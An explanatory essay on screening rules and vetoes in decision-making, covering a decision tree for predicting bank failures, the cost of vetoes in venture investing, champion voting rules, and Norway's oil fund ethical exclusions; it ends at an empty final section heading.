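In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues applied a decision tree to bank failures. The work first appeared as a Bank of England paper in 2014. They studied 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed and 74 had survived. Many of the banks counted as failures kept going only because of government support, so the classification depends partly on judgment.

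Their tree asks four questions about a bank's position at the end of 2006.

1. Is its capital below 4.1 percent of total assets (the leverage ratio)? If so, raise a red flag.
2. Is its stock-market value below 16.8 percent of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding, which comes largely from other institutions and markets instead of ordinary depositors, below about $177 billion? If so, give it a green flag.
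4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, raise a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

The first two questions are vetoes. The Swiss bank UBS got a red flag at once because its leverage ratio was 1.7 percent, even though it passed the tests in questions 2 and 4. A regression would have weighed those strengths against the low leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning. UBS later needed substantial support from the Swiss authorities. The tree missed Wachovia, an American bank that passed both capital tests and had a loan-to-deposit ratio of 1.21. Large subprime exposures contributed to Wachovia's downfall, and the tree has no question about those.

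The table gives approximate numbers of banks in brackets, based on the full sample. Some banks lacked data for some of the indicators.

| Rule | Failed banks flagged, of 42 | Surviving banks flagged, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% (31) | 35% (26) |
| Tree with four questions | 82% (34) | 50% (37) |
| Tree without the wholesale-funding question | 87% (37) | 63% (47) |

Compared with the leverage ratio alone, the full tree catches three or four more failures and raises about 11 more false alarms. It is the better rule only if missing a failing bank is at least three times as bad as flagging a sound one. That may well be true for a supervisor, but a difference of three or four banks is weak evidence for choosing between the rules. Dropping the wholesale-funding question increases both the failures caught and the false alarms, as Luan and colleagues' analysis would predict,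 because that question can clear a bank early but can't flag it.

These figures make all three rules look more accurate than they are, because Aikman and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the same banks. So they also fitted trees and logistic regressions to a random 70 percent of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Each method produced a curve of possible error rates instead of a single pair. Regression did better than trees built by an algorithm when both used four indicators, but worse when they used three. The trees the researchers designed by judgment did slightly better than the algorithm's.

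This supports the paper's modest conclusion that a tree can perform about as well as regression, but it doesn't show that either is better. Each test group contained at most about 35 banks, of which perhaps 13 had failed, and repeating the split doesn't add new failures. The researchers also designed their tree after the crisis, when they already knew that weak funding had brought down many banks. A random split can test whether a rule works on other banks in the same crisis, but not whether it will work in the next one.

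### What carries over to investing

The savings from testing in stages apply most directly to investing. Suppose a $500 round of customer calls rules out 30 percent of ventures, and a $20,000 legal review independently rules out 10 percent. If failing either test vetoes the investment, the order of the tests affects only the cost. Starting with the calls costs an average of $14,500 per venture, compared with $20,450 for starting with the legal review. But an investor can also test in stages without using vetoes, as the employer did by adding up the scores from the cheap assessments before deciding whom to interview.

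When information is costly, a simple tree also needs less experience to work well. In one of Luan and colleagues' simulations, each question had a cost, and a statistical model calculated the best point to stop asking. The model needed roughly 800 past cases to match the best trees when the two kinds of error were equally bad, and about 1,500 when misses were much worse. Few investors have that many past deals with known results.

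The accuracy of any particular cutoff is much less likely to carry over. The signs of a heart attack probably change little from year to year, while the causes of bank failures depend on the crisis and on regulation. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio worked less well for American banks, which already faced a legal limit on it. Old cutoffs and old weights also become less reliable for investors, because markets change and founders learn which numbers investors want to see.

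Combining a model with a minimum may help in an unstable setting. Aikman and colleagues simulated banks that set aside capital according to the default rate on their loans over the previous five years. After a calm period the estimate fell too low, and losses exceeded the banks' capital ten times as often as the rules intended. When the researchers stopped the estimate from falling below half the long-run default rate, losses on loans rated from AA to B never exceeded capital. Part of the improvement probably came from the extra history used to set the minimum. Even so, the result supports using a minimum alongside a model, much as an investor might set gates before adding up a score.

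The balance of harm between misses and false alarms is the feature that applies least to investing. A missed heart attack can kill a patient, and a missed bank failure can cost the public billions, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary stay in coronary care or some extra work for supervisors. That imbalance justifies decision trees that flag half of the harmless cases. An equity investor usually loses more by missing a success than by backing a failure, so copying the hospital's exits would guard against the wrong error.

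A mistaken red flag is also easier to correct than a mistaken rejection. Doctors can move a patient out of coronary care after a day of normal tests, and a supervisor can clear a flagged bank after a closer look. A rejected founder usually goes elsewhere, so a mistaken veto is hard to undo.

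## How many good investments does a veto throw away?

A screen with many vetoes can reject most sound ventures, even if each veto is seldom wrong. The cost depends on what the rejected ventures would have earned, and in venture capital a few of them would have earned most of the profit.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an investor checks n criteria, and each check has a probability e of wrongly flagging a sound venture as fatally flawed. If the errors are independent, the venture avoids every flag with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A rule that rejects on a single flag therefore loses this share of sound ventures:

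L = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each veto wrongly rejects 5 percent of good investments, eight vetoes together reject 34 percent of them, as in the earlier example, and vetoes on all 37 criteria of the original Canadian form would reject 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85 percent. To keep the total loss to 5 percent, each veto could be wrong only 0.64 percent of the time with eight vetoes and 0.14 percent with 37. Probably no one can judge a founder or a market that reliably.

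Requiring two flags out of eight keeps the 28 percent of sound ventures (8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷) that have exactly one, which cuts the loss to about 6 percent. More criteria require a higher threshold. On the 37-item form, a two-flag rule would still reject 56 percent of sound ventures, and the investor would have to require five flags to get the loss below 6 percent.

Correlated errors change these figures. Suppose one founder in ten presents badly and so has a 32 percent chance of being mistakenly flagged on each criterion, while the other nine each have a 2 percent chance. The average error rate is still 5 percent.

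| Who gets the mistaken flags | One flag rejects, 8 criteria | Two flags reject, 8 criteria | One flag rejects, 37 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any founder, independently | 34% | 6% | 85% |
| Mostly one founder in ten | 23% | 9% | 57% |
| Always the same 5 percent, on every criterion | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When mistaken flags are correlated, the strict veto rejects fewer good investments than it would if they were independent, but the two-flag rule can reject more, because a venture with one mistaken flag is more likely to have a second.

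Scores from a real investor suggest the losses can be large. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied an American accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and a few months of training. Before any interviews, employees scored each application independently, and the typical application had nine scores. If the accelerator had used the lowest score instead of the average, almost half of the 120 companies it later funded might not have reached the first interview.

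Using the lowest score is close to giving every judge a veto. If nine judges each independently vetoed about 7 percent of these companies, they would block almost half of them. Some of the 120 later failed, so not every blocked company would have succeeded. But low scores also had causes unrelated to quality. Judges working alone gave a company 8 to 11 percent more if they shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university, so founders who had little in common with the judges would probably be vetoed most often.

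### What a lost success costs

The same mistakes can cost a lender and a venture fund very different amounts. Suppose each considers 1,000 candidates on eight criteria, and each criterion independently flags 5 percent of the candidates that would succeed and 30 percent of those that would fail. A one-flag rule then rejects 34 percent of the successes and 94 percent of the failures, while a two-flag rule rejects 6 percent and 74 percent. Profits are in stakes, where one stake is the amount put into each candidate.

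| | Lender | Venture fund |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 800, each earning 0.08 stakes | 90 earning 2 stakes each, 10 earning 99 each |
| Would fail, losing the stake | 200 | 900 |
| Profit if one flag rejects | 31 | 724 |
| Profit if two flags reject | 9 | 873 |

The lender earns over three times as much with the strict veto, because it takes the interest on more than 12 good loans to make up for one default. For the fund, losing an average success costs as much as backing nearly 12 failures, so the two-flag rule earns more. (The possible payoff also affects which flaws are fatal in the first place, through the I/V threshold.)

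But the strict veto earns more per stake (6.1 against 2.7), so it is again the better rule for a fund that can afford only the 118 deals that pass the veto.

That advice assumes the ten exceptional ventures attract no more flags than ordinary successes do. They may attract as many flags as the failures do if unusual ideas look wrong to most people. In that case the strict veto keeps an average of 0.6 of the ten, and its profit falls from 724 to 125. The two-flag rule keeps 2.6 and earns 193. How much a veto costs a venture fund therefore depends heavily on whether the best ventures look flawed at the start.

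The fund's result also depends much more on luck. A lender that wrongly rejects a third of its sound borrowers loses close to a third of its interest every year. If a fund rejects good ventures at the same rate and its pool contains only one exceptional venture, it has a one-in-three chance of rejecting that venture and missing most of the profit.

### How concentrated are the returns?

Even among small inventions, returns are concentrated in a few. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) estimated the returns on 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Six of those 75 had annual returns above 1,400 percent, while 60 percent of the 75 lost money. Fewer than 3 percent of the 1,091 inventions made a profit, yet a portfolio of all of them would have returned 11.4 percent a year. That is more than a risk-free investment returns but less than early-stage venture capital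 funds return over the long run. A veto that wrongly rejected 34 percent of sound inventions at random would have had less than a one in ten chance of keeping all six of the best. However, an invention that costs little to develop and sells quickly can have a very high rate of return without earning much money.

Start-ups show a similar pattern. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) examined 8,603 rounds of venture financing from 2006 to 2015. Nearly half returned nothing. Among seed rounds, the earliest, at least three quarters returned nothing, but the top 1 percent returned at least 125 times the investment. If an investor had put the same amount into every seed round, that top 1 percent alone would have returned at least 1.25 times the total invested. In rounds from Series C onwards, when companies are more mature, the top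 1 percent returned at least 20 times the investment. The returns were unknown for more than half of the rounds in the original data, so the exact percentiles are uncertain.

One deal can also change a small fund's results. Jang and Kaplan report that 63 of their investor's companies raised less than $10 million each and were worth 2.5 times the investment on average. One of them had sold for almost 70 times the investment, and without it the average would have been about 1.4 times.

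The most recent figures, from Jackson and Strebulaev's *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (2026), measure concentration among investors. The top 1 percent of American venture capitalists, about 120 people, made the investments that earned about 57 percent of the industry's net profits, and the top 5 percent accounted for about 90 percent. The leading investors may simply be more skilled or have better access to good companies, so these figures don't show that each investor depends on a few deals. Jackson and Strebulaev also cite an earlier study of a single fund in which 8 percent of the investments produced 55 percent of the gross returns. In a fund with 25 investments, that would be two deals. A veto that wrongly rejected 34 percent of sound ventures would have a 56 percent chance of rejecting at least one of them.

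### One approval or everyone's approval

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same trade-off in organisations. It compares a hierarchy, where every evaluator must approve a project, with a polyarchy, where any one evaluator can approve it. A set of vetoes works like a hierarchy, with criteria in place of evaluators.

Take two independent evaluators who each approve a good project with probability p and a bad one with probability q. If both must approve, they accept a share p² of the good projects. If one approval is enough, they accept 1 − (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p) for good projects and 2q(1 − q) for bad ones. Let s be the share of projects that are good, G the gain from a good project and B the loss from a bad one. One approval is then the better rule if

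s × G × p(1 − p) > (1 − s) × B × q(1 − q)

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, requiring both approvals accepts 64 percent of good projects and 9 percent of bad ones. Requiring only one accepts 96 percent and 51 percent. If half of all projects are good, requiring only one approval is better when a good project earns more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses. If only one in ten is good, a good project has to earn about 12 times what a bad one loses. As with the three warning signs, early-stage investing combines a high failure rate, which favours a strict rule, with large payoffs, which favour a loose one.

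A rule can also fall between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best level of consensus for a committee, given the two kinds of error and the cost of evaluating projects. Rejecting a venture at its second flag out of eight is an intermediate rule, because it requires seven approvals out of eight.

Extra evaluators help less when they tend to miss the same good investments. Kumar and Operti (2023), in *Missed chances and unfulfilled hopes*, compared the patent renewal decisions of 42 firms in the mobile phone industry with measures of patent quality. Firms were more likely to drop good inventions by people who worked far from headquarters or whose collaborators weren't closely connected with one another. A second evaluator at headquarters would probably overlook the same inventions, so letting either evaluator approve an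 invention would save fewer good ones than the formula implies.

### Letting one champion decide

Many venture firms let a single partner approve an investment in a new company. Malenko and colleagues sent a survey to 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 replied. For seed investments, 60 percent let one partner, the champion, make the deal even if the others disagree. Another 30 percent allow it unless someone vetoes it. The share using a champion rule falls to 20 percent for early-stage investments, the next stage, and is lower still for mature companies. Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the same partners change their rule as companies grow.

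The veto appears to matter little in practice. In 90 percent of the committees, an enthusiastic champion was enough to persuade the others to support a seed deal, whatever the formal rule. In *Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper, the firms say they use the champion rule because it helps them catch exceptional companies.

Malenko and colleagues built a model to show when this makes sense. A venture's value is the sum of its characteristics:

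V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ

Each partner can judge only one characteristic, such as the technology or the team, and votes without hearing the others' views. The characteristics have "heavy tails", meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. When the sum of such values is enormous, it is usually because one of them is enormous. The best ventures therefore tend to have one extraordinary characteristic and several mediocre ones, so most partners will be judging a mediocre one.

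In this model, partners under a champion rule know that one yes vote is enough, so they vote yes only if what they see is very good. If the rule requires more votes, each partner sets a lower bar.

In a numerical example, a fund has five partners and makes 25 investments. Half of all ventures fail whatever their quality.

| Votes needed, of 5 | Chance that one investment returns at least 10 times the stake | Chance of at least one such return in 25 investments |
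|---|---|---|
| 1 (champion) | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.65% | 15% |

The difference between the champion rule and majority rule is much larger than the difference between majority rule and unanimity. But Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent signals exaggerates the champion rule's advantage. The rule can also stop being the best one if partners push pet projects. It still misses many stars, because the example has 20 characteristics and only five partners. For the most extreme ventures, there is a one-in-four chance that at least one partner can see the quality that makes them exceptional.

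A more serious limitation for judging vetoes is that the model doesn't allow for fatal flaws. It adds up the characteristics, and each has a lower limit but no upper one, so a large enough strength can outweigh any set of weaknesses. If the characteristics were multiplied, as in Kremer's theory, one near zero would cancel an extraordinary strength. The model shows that a veto is costly when strengths can offset flaws, but whether they can is the point in dispute.

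The accelerator chose companies by their average score after the final interview. To test the rules on real companies, Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 that it funded but would not have chosen by highest single score with 63 that it turned down but would have chosen that way. The funded companies were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business. The companies it turned down had valuations roughly 45 percent higher, but this result is only weakly significant and is based on 79 companies with a known valuation.

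The accelerator funded and trained only the companies with high average scores, which may explain some of their better survival. The champions' favourites reached higher valuations without that help, which makes those valuations more impressive. But more of the favourites failed, and only companies that raised money again could have a new valuation, so the comparison may favour the group with more failures. A company with one very high score also didn't necessarily have a very low one, so the comparison tests enthusiasm more than flaws.

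### Backing strengths or avoiding losses

Investors who defend the champion rule often say they look for great strengths, not the absence of weaknesses. In remarks that Malenko and colleagues quote, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that Google, Facebook, eBay and Oracle all had massive flaws as young companies, along with overpowering strengths. Firms that add up all their partners' scores get "the mush in the middle, with no big flaws but no great strengths".

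Andreessen's complaint is about averages, so it counts against a weighted score as well as a veto. It supports something closer to a disjunctive rule, under which a single outstanding quality is enough to justify investing.

The four companies are weak evidence because Andreessen chose them after they had succeeded. Many failed start-ups may also have had a massive flaw and an overpowering strength. Psychology does give the argument some support. *Outlier Neglect*, a research project at the Wharton business school, reports that people judge a set of options by its average even when only the best one matters, such as when a company tests several malaria drugs and can sell whichever works best. An investor with this habit would underestimate how much they lose by missing a rare success.

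A veto can help a fund avoid some easily spotted losses and put the money into better companies, but rejecting one very large winner can outweigh that gain. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 25 ventures, and a veto would have removed five that failed. If the fund's other deals return 2.5 times the stake on average, reinvesting that $5 million in similar deals would return $12.5 million. But if the veto also removed one company that would have returned 50 times its stake, the fund would forgo $47.5 million even after reinvesting that stake, nearly four times what the veto gained. To break even, the veto would need to reject about 19 failures for each such company.

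Some flaws easily meet that standard. For example, a company whose product is illegal to sell is very unlikely to become the next Google. A veto on inexperienced founders or an unproven market is much harder to defend, since many exceptional companies had both at the start.

The reply is also stronger for some investors than for others. Fitzgerald and Ray suggest that a large, established firm can survive a run of failures while it waits for a big success. A young fund may need steady results to build a reputation, even if that means missing a few outstanding companies. A strict veto may be sensible for such a fund, even though it lowers expected profit.

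### What happened to the ventures investors turned down?

Jang and Kaplan have some of the best data on this, from an early-stage investor in Chicago that considered 8,815 deals. It scored 366 companies in detail and funded 114 of them. Of the companies it scored but turned down, 60 percent went on to raise at least $1 million in venture capital, and 15 percent raised at least $10 million. Of the companies it funded, 32 percent raised more than $10 million.

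These percentages imply that about 37 of the companies the investor scored and turned down later passed $10 million, about as many as among those it funded. By this measure, it missed about half of the strong companies it scored. It also turned down thousands without scoring them. Roughly 10 percent of all the companies it considered reached $10 million, so it probably missed about 750 more.

Most of those 750 were not avoidable mistakes, because the investor had money for only about 114 companies. About 36 of the companies it chose raised at least $10 million, compared with about 11 if it had picked at random. Raising $10 million is also an imperfect sign of success. Only half of the investor's companies that did so were worth more than three times the investment, and the one that sold for almost 70 times the investment had raised less than $1 million.

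The investor passed on the unscored companies for many reasons, including location, stage, price and concerns about the business. To find the error rate of a particular veto, researchers would need to know how many companies the investor rejected because of that veto alone and what happened to them.

Televised pitches seem like another good source because the rejections are public. Daniel Blaseg and Lars Hornuf studied 2,768 ventures that pitched on the Canadian, German, British or American version of *Dragons' Den*. According to the University of Bremen, they found that the investors' money and screening mattered most to whether ventures survived, attracted web traffic and made sales. The investors may have chosen well, their money may have helped, or both.

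Esade's *Heavenly ventures* describes a larger version of the study, with more than 2,900 ventures. Investors made offers to 45.8 percent of the entrepreneurs, but only 38.1 percent of those received the money. Of the ventures with an offer, 37.6 percent failed within 24 months, which is a rate of false acceptances. Estimating how many successes the investors turned away would require the results of the other 54 percent.

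Even those results would not carry over directly to ordinary rejections. The average venture's web traffic rose by almost 490 percent after its appearance, so companies that left without a deal still got publicity that few rejected start-ups receive.

### Why famous misses don't give an error rate

The best-known venture to leave *Shark Tank* without a deal is the Ring doorbell. Jamie Siminoff pitched it in 2013 and drew a lot of criticism. Five years later, Esade recounts, Amazon bought the company for $1.2 billion. Some investors publish their own misses, such as Bessemer Venture Partners, whose "anti-portfolio" includes Google and Facebook.

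Such cases show that experienced investors can turn down extremely valuable companies, but not how often this happens, because nobody publishes a list of the rejected companies that failed. Suppose a firm has turned down 30,000 companies, regrets rejecting 20 of them, and has backed 10 equally successful ones. Only one in 1,500 of its rejections was a costly mistake, but it missed 20 of the 30 best companies it saw, or 67 percent. Neither rate can be calculated from the list of 20 alone.

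A list of missed investments may also be incomplete, because a company that would have succeeded with the investor's money but closed without it looks like a correct rejection. Investors who learn only from the deals they accepted won't discover the mistake either.

When an investor has turned down a company that became famous, it is often unclear whether a veto was the reason. The investor may have objected to the price, or every score may have been mediocre. A miss counts against a veto only if the investor rejected the company for a single flaw and a different rule would have accepted it. That rule would also have accepted other companies with the same flaw, so their losses belong in the comparison. If a looser rule would have accepted Ring and 200 companies that failed, with an equal stake in each, the investor would have to subtract 200 lost stakes from the profit on Ring.

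Following up every rejected company would solve most of these problems, but exceptional companies are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If one rejected venture in 500 becomes a huge success, a sample of 500 rejections has a 37 percent chance of containing none. An investor who found none could easily conclude that the veto had not reduced returns.

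## Which flaws should be vetoes, and who may override them?

Investors who can't yet measure what a veto costs them can still decide what it is for. A veto can reject ventures with a flaw that predicts failure, exclude investments that break a law or a principle, or reduce the workload when, for example, two analysts must review 1,000 applications. Its purpose determines what evidence should support it and who may make exceptions.

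| Reason for the veto | Evidence that would justify it | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw predicts failure | results of ventures with and without the flaw, or a strong causal argument | the investment committee, if it learns a new fact about this venture |
| The investment breaks a law or principle | the law, or a principle that the fund's owners have adopted | for a law, nobody; for a principle, only its authors, by changing the rule for every case |
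| The veto saves time | hours saved, and a check that few good ventures are among the rejects | anyone willing to do the full review |

Confusing these reasons leads to mistakes. The Canadian angel group turned away spas and daycare centres because they didn't fit its plans, so its rejections are not evidence that such businesses fail. An investor who defends a ban on tobacco shares by pointing to their poor returns loses that defence when the shares do well. A flaw can also warrant a veto for more than one reason. A product that is illegal to sell is usually a bad investment too, and showing that it would make money doesn't remove the legal objection.

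### Four questions for a predictive veto

Before making a flaw a predictive veto, an investor should ask four questions in this order.

1. If the flaw stays as it is, will the investment almost certainly lose money? If not, give the venture a low score on that criterion and carry on.
2. Can the company repair the flaw, or can a lower price make up for it? If so, set a condition or a price.
3. Can the investor see the flaw reliably at this stage? If not, find out more first.
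4. Could a very large success still justify the risk? If so, don't reject.

Suppose a start-up has invented a sensor that finds leaks in hospital oxygen pipes. The university where the founder developed it owns the patent and hasn't licensed it. The founder has never run a company. Hospitals spend only $4 million a year on such equipment, though the sensor might also work on industrial gas pipes, a market of $400 million. The investor would pay $1 million for 20 percent of the shares.

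With a licence and an experienced founder, the company would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding with hospitals, which would make it worth $6 million. If it did, it would have a 20 percent chance of also succeeding in industry, which would raise its value to $120 million. The investor's shares would be worth $1.2 million if it succeeded only with hospitals and $24 million if it succeeded in both markets, for an average of about $1.73 million across all outcomes, including failure.

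| | No right to the technology | Inexperienced founder | Small first market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain loss if nothing changes? | yes | no | yes, without a second market |
| Can repair or price fix it? | a licence can | an experienced manager may help | no |
| Reliably visible now? | yes, after a legal check | poorly | only the first market is |
| Could the upside still pay? | no | yes | yes |
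| Verdict | no money until the company has a licence | no veto, but a lower score | no veto yet; test the second market |

The missing licence is the only one of the three flaws that should block payment. The university could stop all sales, and it would have more reason to do so if the sensor sold well, so a large potential return doesn't offset the problem. Nor does a bigger stake, because a share of a company that can't lawfully sell its product is worth little. But the university may well be willing to grant a licence, so the investor should keep talking and make a signed licence a condition of the deal. If the university had already licensed the patent exclusively to a competitor that refused to share it, the investor should reject the venture.

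The founder's inexperience makes success less likely but not impossible. If it cuts the chance of succeeding with hospitals from 30 to 20 percent, the investor's average payoff falls to about $1.15 million, still more than the stake. Investors also judge founders unreliably, as the accelerator's judges did when they favoured founders like themselves.

The small market is the hardest case. With a 20 percent chance of success and no customers beyond hospitals, the investor would get back $240,000 on average and need 83 percent of the company to break even. The investment therefore depends on the company having at least a 17 percent chance of succeeding in industry after succeeding with hospitals. The assumed chance is 20 percent, but nobody can estimate it that precisely from a first meeting. The investor should pay for a trial on industrial pipes and hold back the rest of the money until the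 results are in. If the sensor can't work on industrial pipes and has no other large market, the small market becomes a veto.

### What an average can hide

The exclusion lists of large investors are the best examples of vetoes of principle. Many of these investors also use ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Portfolio Adviser describes an EDHEC Business School study, *Do ESG Scores and ESG Screening Tell the Same Story?*, that compares the two methods. The study found that some share indices with high average ESG scores had more than 25 percent of their weight in companies that failed widely accepted "do no harm" criteria.

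An index that includes harmful companies can have a higher average score than one that excludes them. If three quarters of an index is in companies that score 80 and one quarter is in harmful companies that score 50, the average is 72.5. An index of harmless companies that all score 70 would rank lower. The same can happen within a single company's score, where a tobacco producer's good marks for its board and its emissions may offset the harm from its products.

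The 25 percent figure applies to some indices but is not typical. The researchers found that excluding harmful companies raises average scores, so the two methods mostly agree. They suggest screening out harmful companies first, like the gates described earlier, and then using scores to choose among the rest. An investor who objects to owning any tobacco company can't rely on a high average score.

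### Norway's ethical exclusions

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's petroleum wealth in about 7,200 companies. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics examined companies and recommended exclusions, and the board of the central bank, Norges Bank, made the decisions. The council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes two kinds of criteria.

- Product criteria cover tobacco, recreational cannabis, coal and certain weapons, including nuclear ones. Apart from coal, where the Bank acted without the Council, exclusion followed almost automatically.
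- Conduct criteria cover matters such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. Here the Bank could exclude a company but didn't have to. It considered how serious the violation was, how closely the company was involved and how likely it was to happen again.

From 2016 the coal rule covered companies that earned at least 30 percent of their income from coal burned for energy, or based at least 30 percent of their business on it. A large company could mine or burn a lot of coal and still stay below 30 percent if it had enough other business. In 2019 the government added absolute limits of 20 million tonnes of coal mined a year and 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired generating capacity, which apply regardless of a company's other business.

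At the end of 2025 the fund had excluded 115 companies on the Council's advice and another 65 under the coal rule. The Council reviewed the exclusion list every year, and 20 companies came off it between 2015 and 2025. Companies facing exclusion for their conduct could comment on the draft recommendation.

*Responsible investment 2025*, by NBIM, the arm of Norges Bank that manages the fund, estimates the effect on returns from shares. It also covers separate "risk-based" divestments, in which NBIM sells or avoids companies because it expects their environmental, social or governance problems to cost investors money.

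| Type of veto | Period | Total effect on return, percentage points | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product exclusions | since 2006 | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Conduct exclusions | since 2006 | +1.10 | +0.01 |
| All ethical exclusions | since 2006 | −2.42 | −0.03 |
| Risk-based divestments | since 2012 | +0.68 | +0.01 |

The ethical exclusions cost about 300 kroner a year on a million kroner of shares. Most of the loss comes from excluding weapons manufacturers, whose shares have boomed, so the estimate depends heavily on the end date of the period measured. IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, reports that some asset owners have dropped all their screens while others have introduced stronger ones.

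These figures can't show whether the ethical exclusions were right. A country may consider the principle of excluding weapons manufacturers well worth the loss of 0.04 points a year. The gain from conduct exclusions doesn't justify them either, since the Council made its assessments without regard to returns.

Risk-based divestments are predictive vetoes, so returns are the right test for them. NBIM has made 633 such divestments and reversed 39. In one, it sold a steel producer in 2018 over poor safety and environmental liabilities. The shares at first matched or slightly beat the market, but by 2025 the sale had gained the fund 115 million kroner. Together, the divestments have added 0.01 percentage points a year to the fund's return, which is too little to rule out luck, and in 2025 they lowered it by 0.04 points.

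### The suspension and the review

On 7 November 2025 the Ministry of Finance suspended the system. The Council may still pass information about companies to Norges Bank but can't recommend excluding them, and the Bank can reverse existing exclusions but can't add new ones. ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objects in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that the suspension skipped the usual committee stage.

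The suspension followed a long dispute over companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza. The fund had excluded Caterpillar, whose machines the Israeli military used. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the same reasoning would force the fund to sell its shares in a large American technology company. He argued that excluding some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund.

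The government overrode the whole rule rather than a decision about one company, and the override rightly came from the authority that had written the rule. But the government acted because it could see which companies might be excluded next, and if a principle is dropped once it affects a very large company, it is partly a financial calculation. Stoltenberg's defenders can reply that paying for the welfare of future generations is also an ethical duty. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the rules had limited the cost of exclusions from the start.

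A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, reported on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the business school where one committee member teaches, sets out the main proposals. The Bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The Council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The fund could also buy shares in nuclear weapons producers based in those allies of Norway that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Britain and France).

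Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones in some cases. In those cases an ethical breach would no longer be a veto, because a high enough expected return could compensate for it. The nuclear exception is different because it openly changes a principle for a defined group of companies and leaves the ban in force for all others.

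The public would also find it harder to see when the Bank had waived an exclusion. The committee wants the Bank to keep publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them. But the Council's advice would stay secret, Tollersrud writes, so outsiders might not learn which companies the Council had flagged and the Bank had kept.

The proposals still have to go through public consultation, a government decision and parliament. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Progress Party supports investing in nuclear weapons producers. The Greens and the Socialist Left oppose it, and the minority Labour government needs their votes for its budget.

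### Must-meet and should-meet criteria

Companies that develop products often use vetoes to save time. In the stage-gate process, which Robert Cooper described in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990), managers divide a project into stages and decide at a "gate" before each stage whether to fund it. At each gate, they first check a list of yes-or-no must-meet criteria, and a single no can stop the project. They then score the remaining projects on should-meet criteria, such as market size or advantage over competitors, where strengths can offset weaknesses. An online TeachBooks textbook similarly defines the best choice as the option with the highest weighted rating among those that meet every "veto-criterion".

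Cooper's first gate is gentle, with only a handful of criteria. It usually leaves out financial ones because managers know little about a new idea's costs and sales. Legal, technical and regulatory problems that could kill the project come up at the second gate, after a quick and inexpensive investigation. The sensor company's missing licence should also be considered at that gate, since an analyst is unlikely to spot it in a short application.

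A must-meet list can mix all three reasons for a veto. "Fits our strategy" mainly saves time, "complies with our safety policy" is a matter of law or principle, and not meeting "is technically feasible" predicts failure. If the list doesn't separate these reasons, managers may waive the safety policy as casually as they would waive the strategy requirement for a promising idea.

A time-saving veto is worth keeping only if the investor lacks the time to review every application in full. Suppose a full review takes five hours and a ten-minute check removes 600 of 1,000 applications. Checking all 1,000 takes about 167 hours and saves 3,000 hours of review. The veto can be a good rule even if its criterion predicts success poorly, provided the 400 remaining applications contain more good ventures than the investor can fund.

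### Scoring before judging

Once the quick vetoes have narrowed the options, investors have time for a slower method. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed one in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). The decision-makers first agree on a short list of criteria. They then use facts to assess each criterion separately, as independently of the others as possible. They discuss the decision as a whole only after they have all the scores. They may use intuition at that point and don't have to follow a formula.

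The method is meant to stop an early impression from colouring later judgments. Without it, an investor who likes the founder may judge the market generously as well. Much of the evidence for the method comes from job interviews. Interviewers predict performance better when they ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers separately than when they just talk. It is less certain that the method improves investment results.

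Separate scoring makes errors more independent, so a strict veto can reject more sound ventures, as in the earlier example with eight criteria. An investor who uses separate scoring should therefore keep vetoes for the few flaws that pass the four questions and let the other scores offset one another.

### Setting thresholds in advance

A threshold protects against favouritism only if the investor sets it before seeing the candidates. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005) by asking people to choose between a man and a woman for jobs such as police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the man had. The bias disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex. An investor who already likes a founder can likewise decide that the founder's lack of experience doesn't matter.

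Experience at Norway's fund suggests that a numerical limit also makes a veto easier to apply. The fund's coal rule and its rule on unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions both date from 2016. The coal rule, which has fixed limits, had led to 65 exclusions by the end of 2025. The emissions rule has no fixed limit, and Tveitdal reports that it has led to only four. The limits probably don't explain the whole difference, because many companies plainly depend on coal, while the Bank must judge emissions case by case.

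### When to allow an exception

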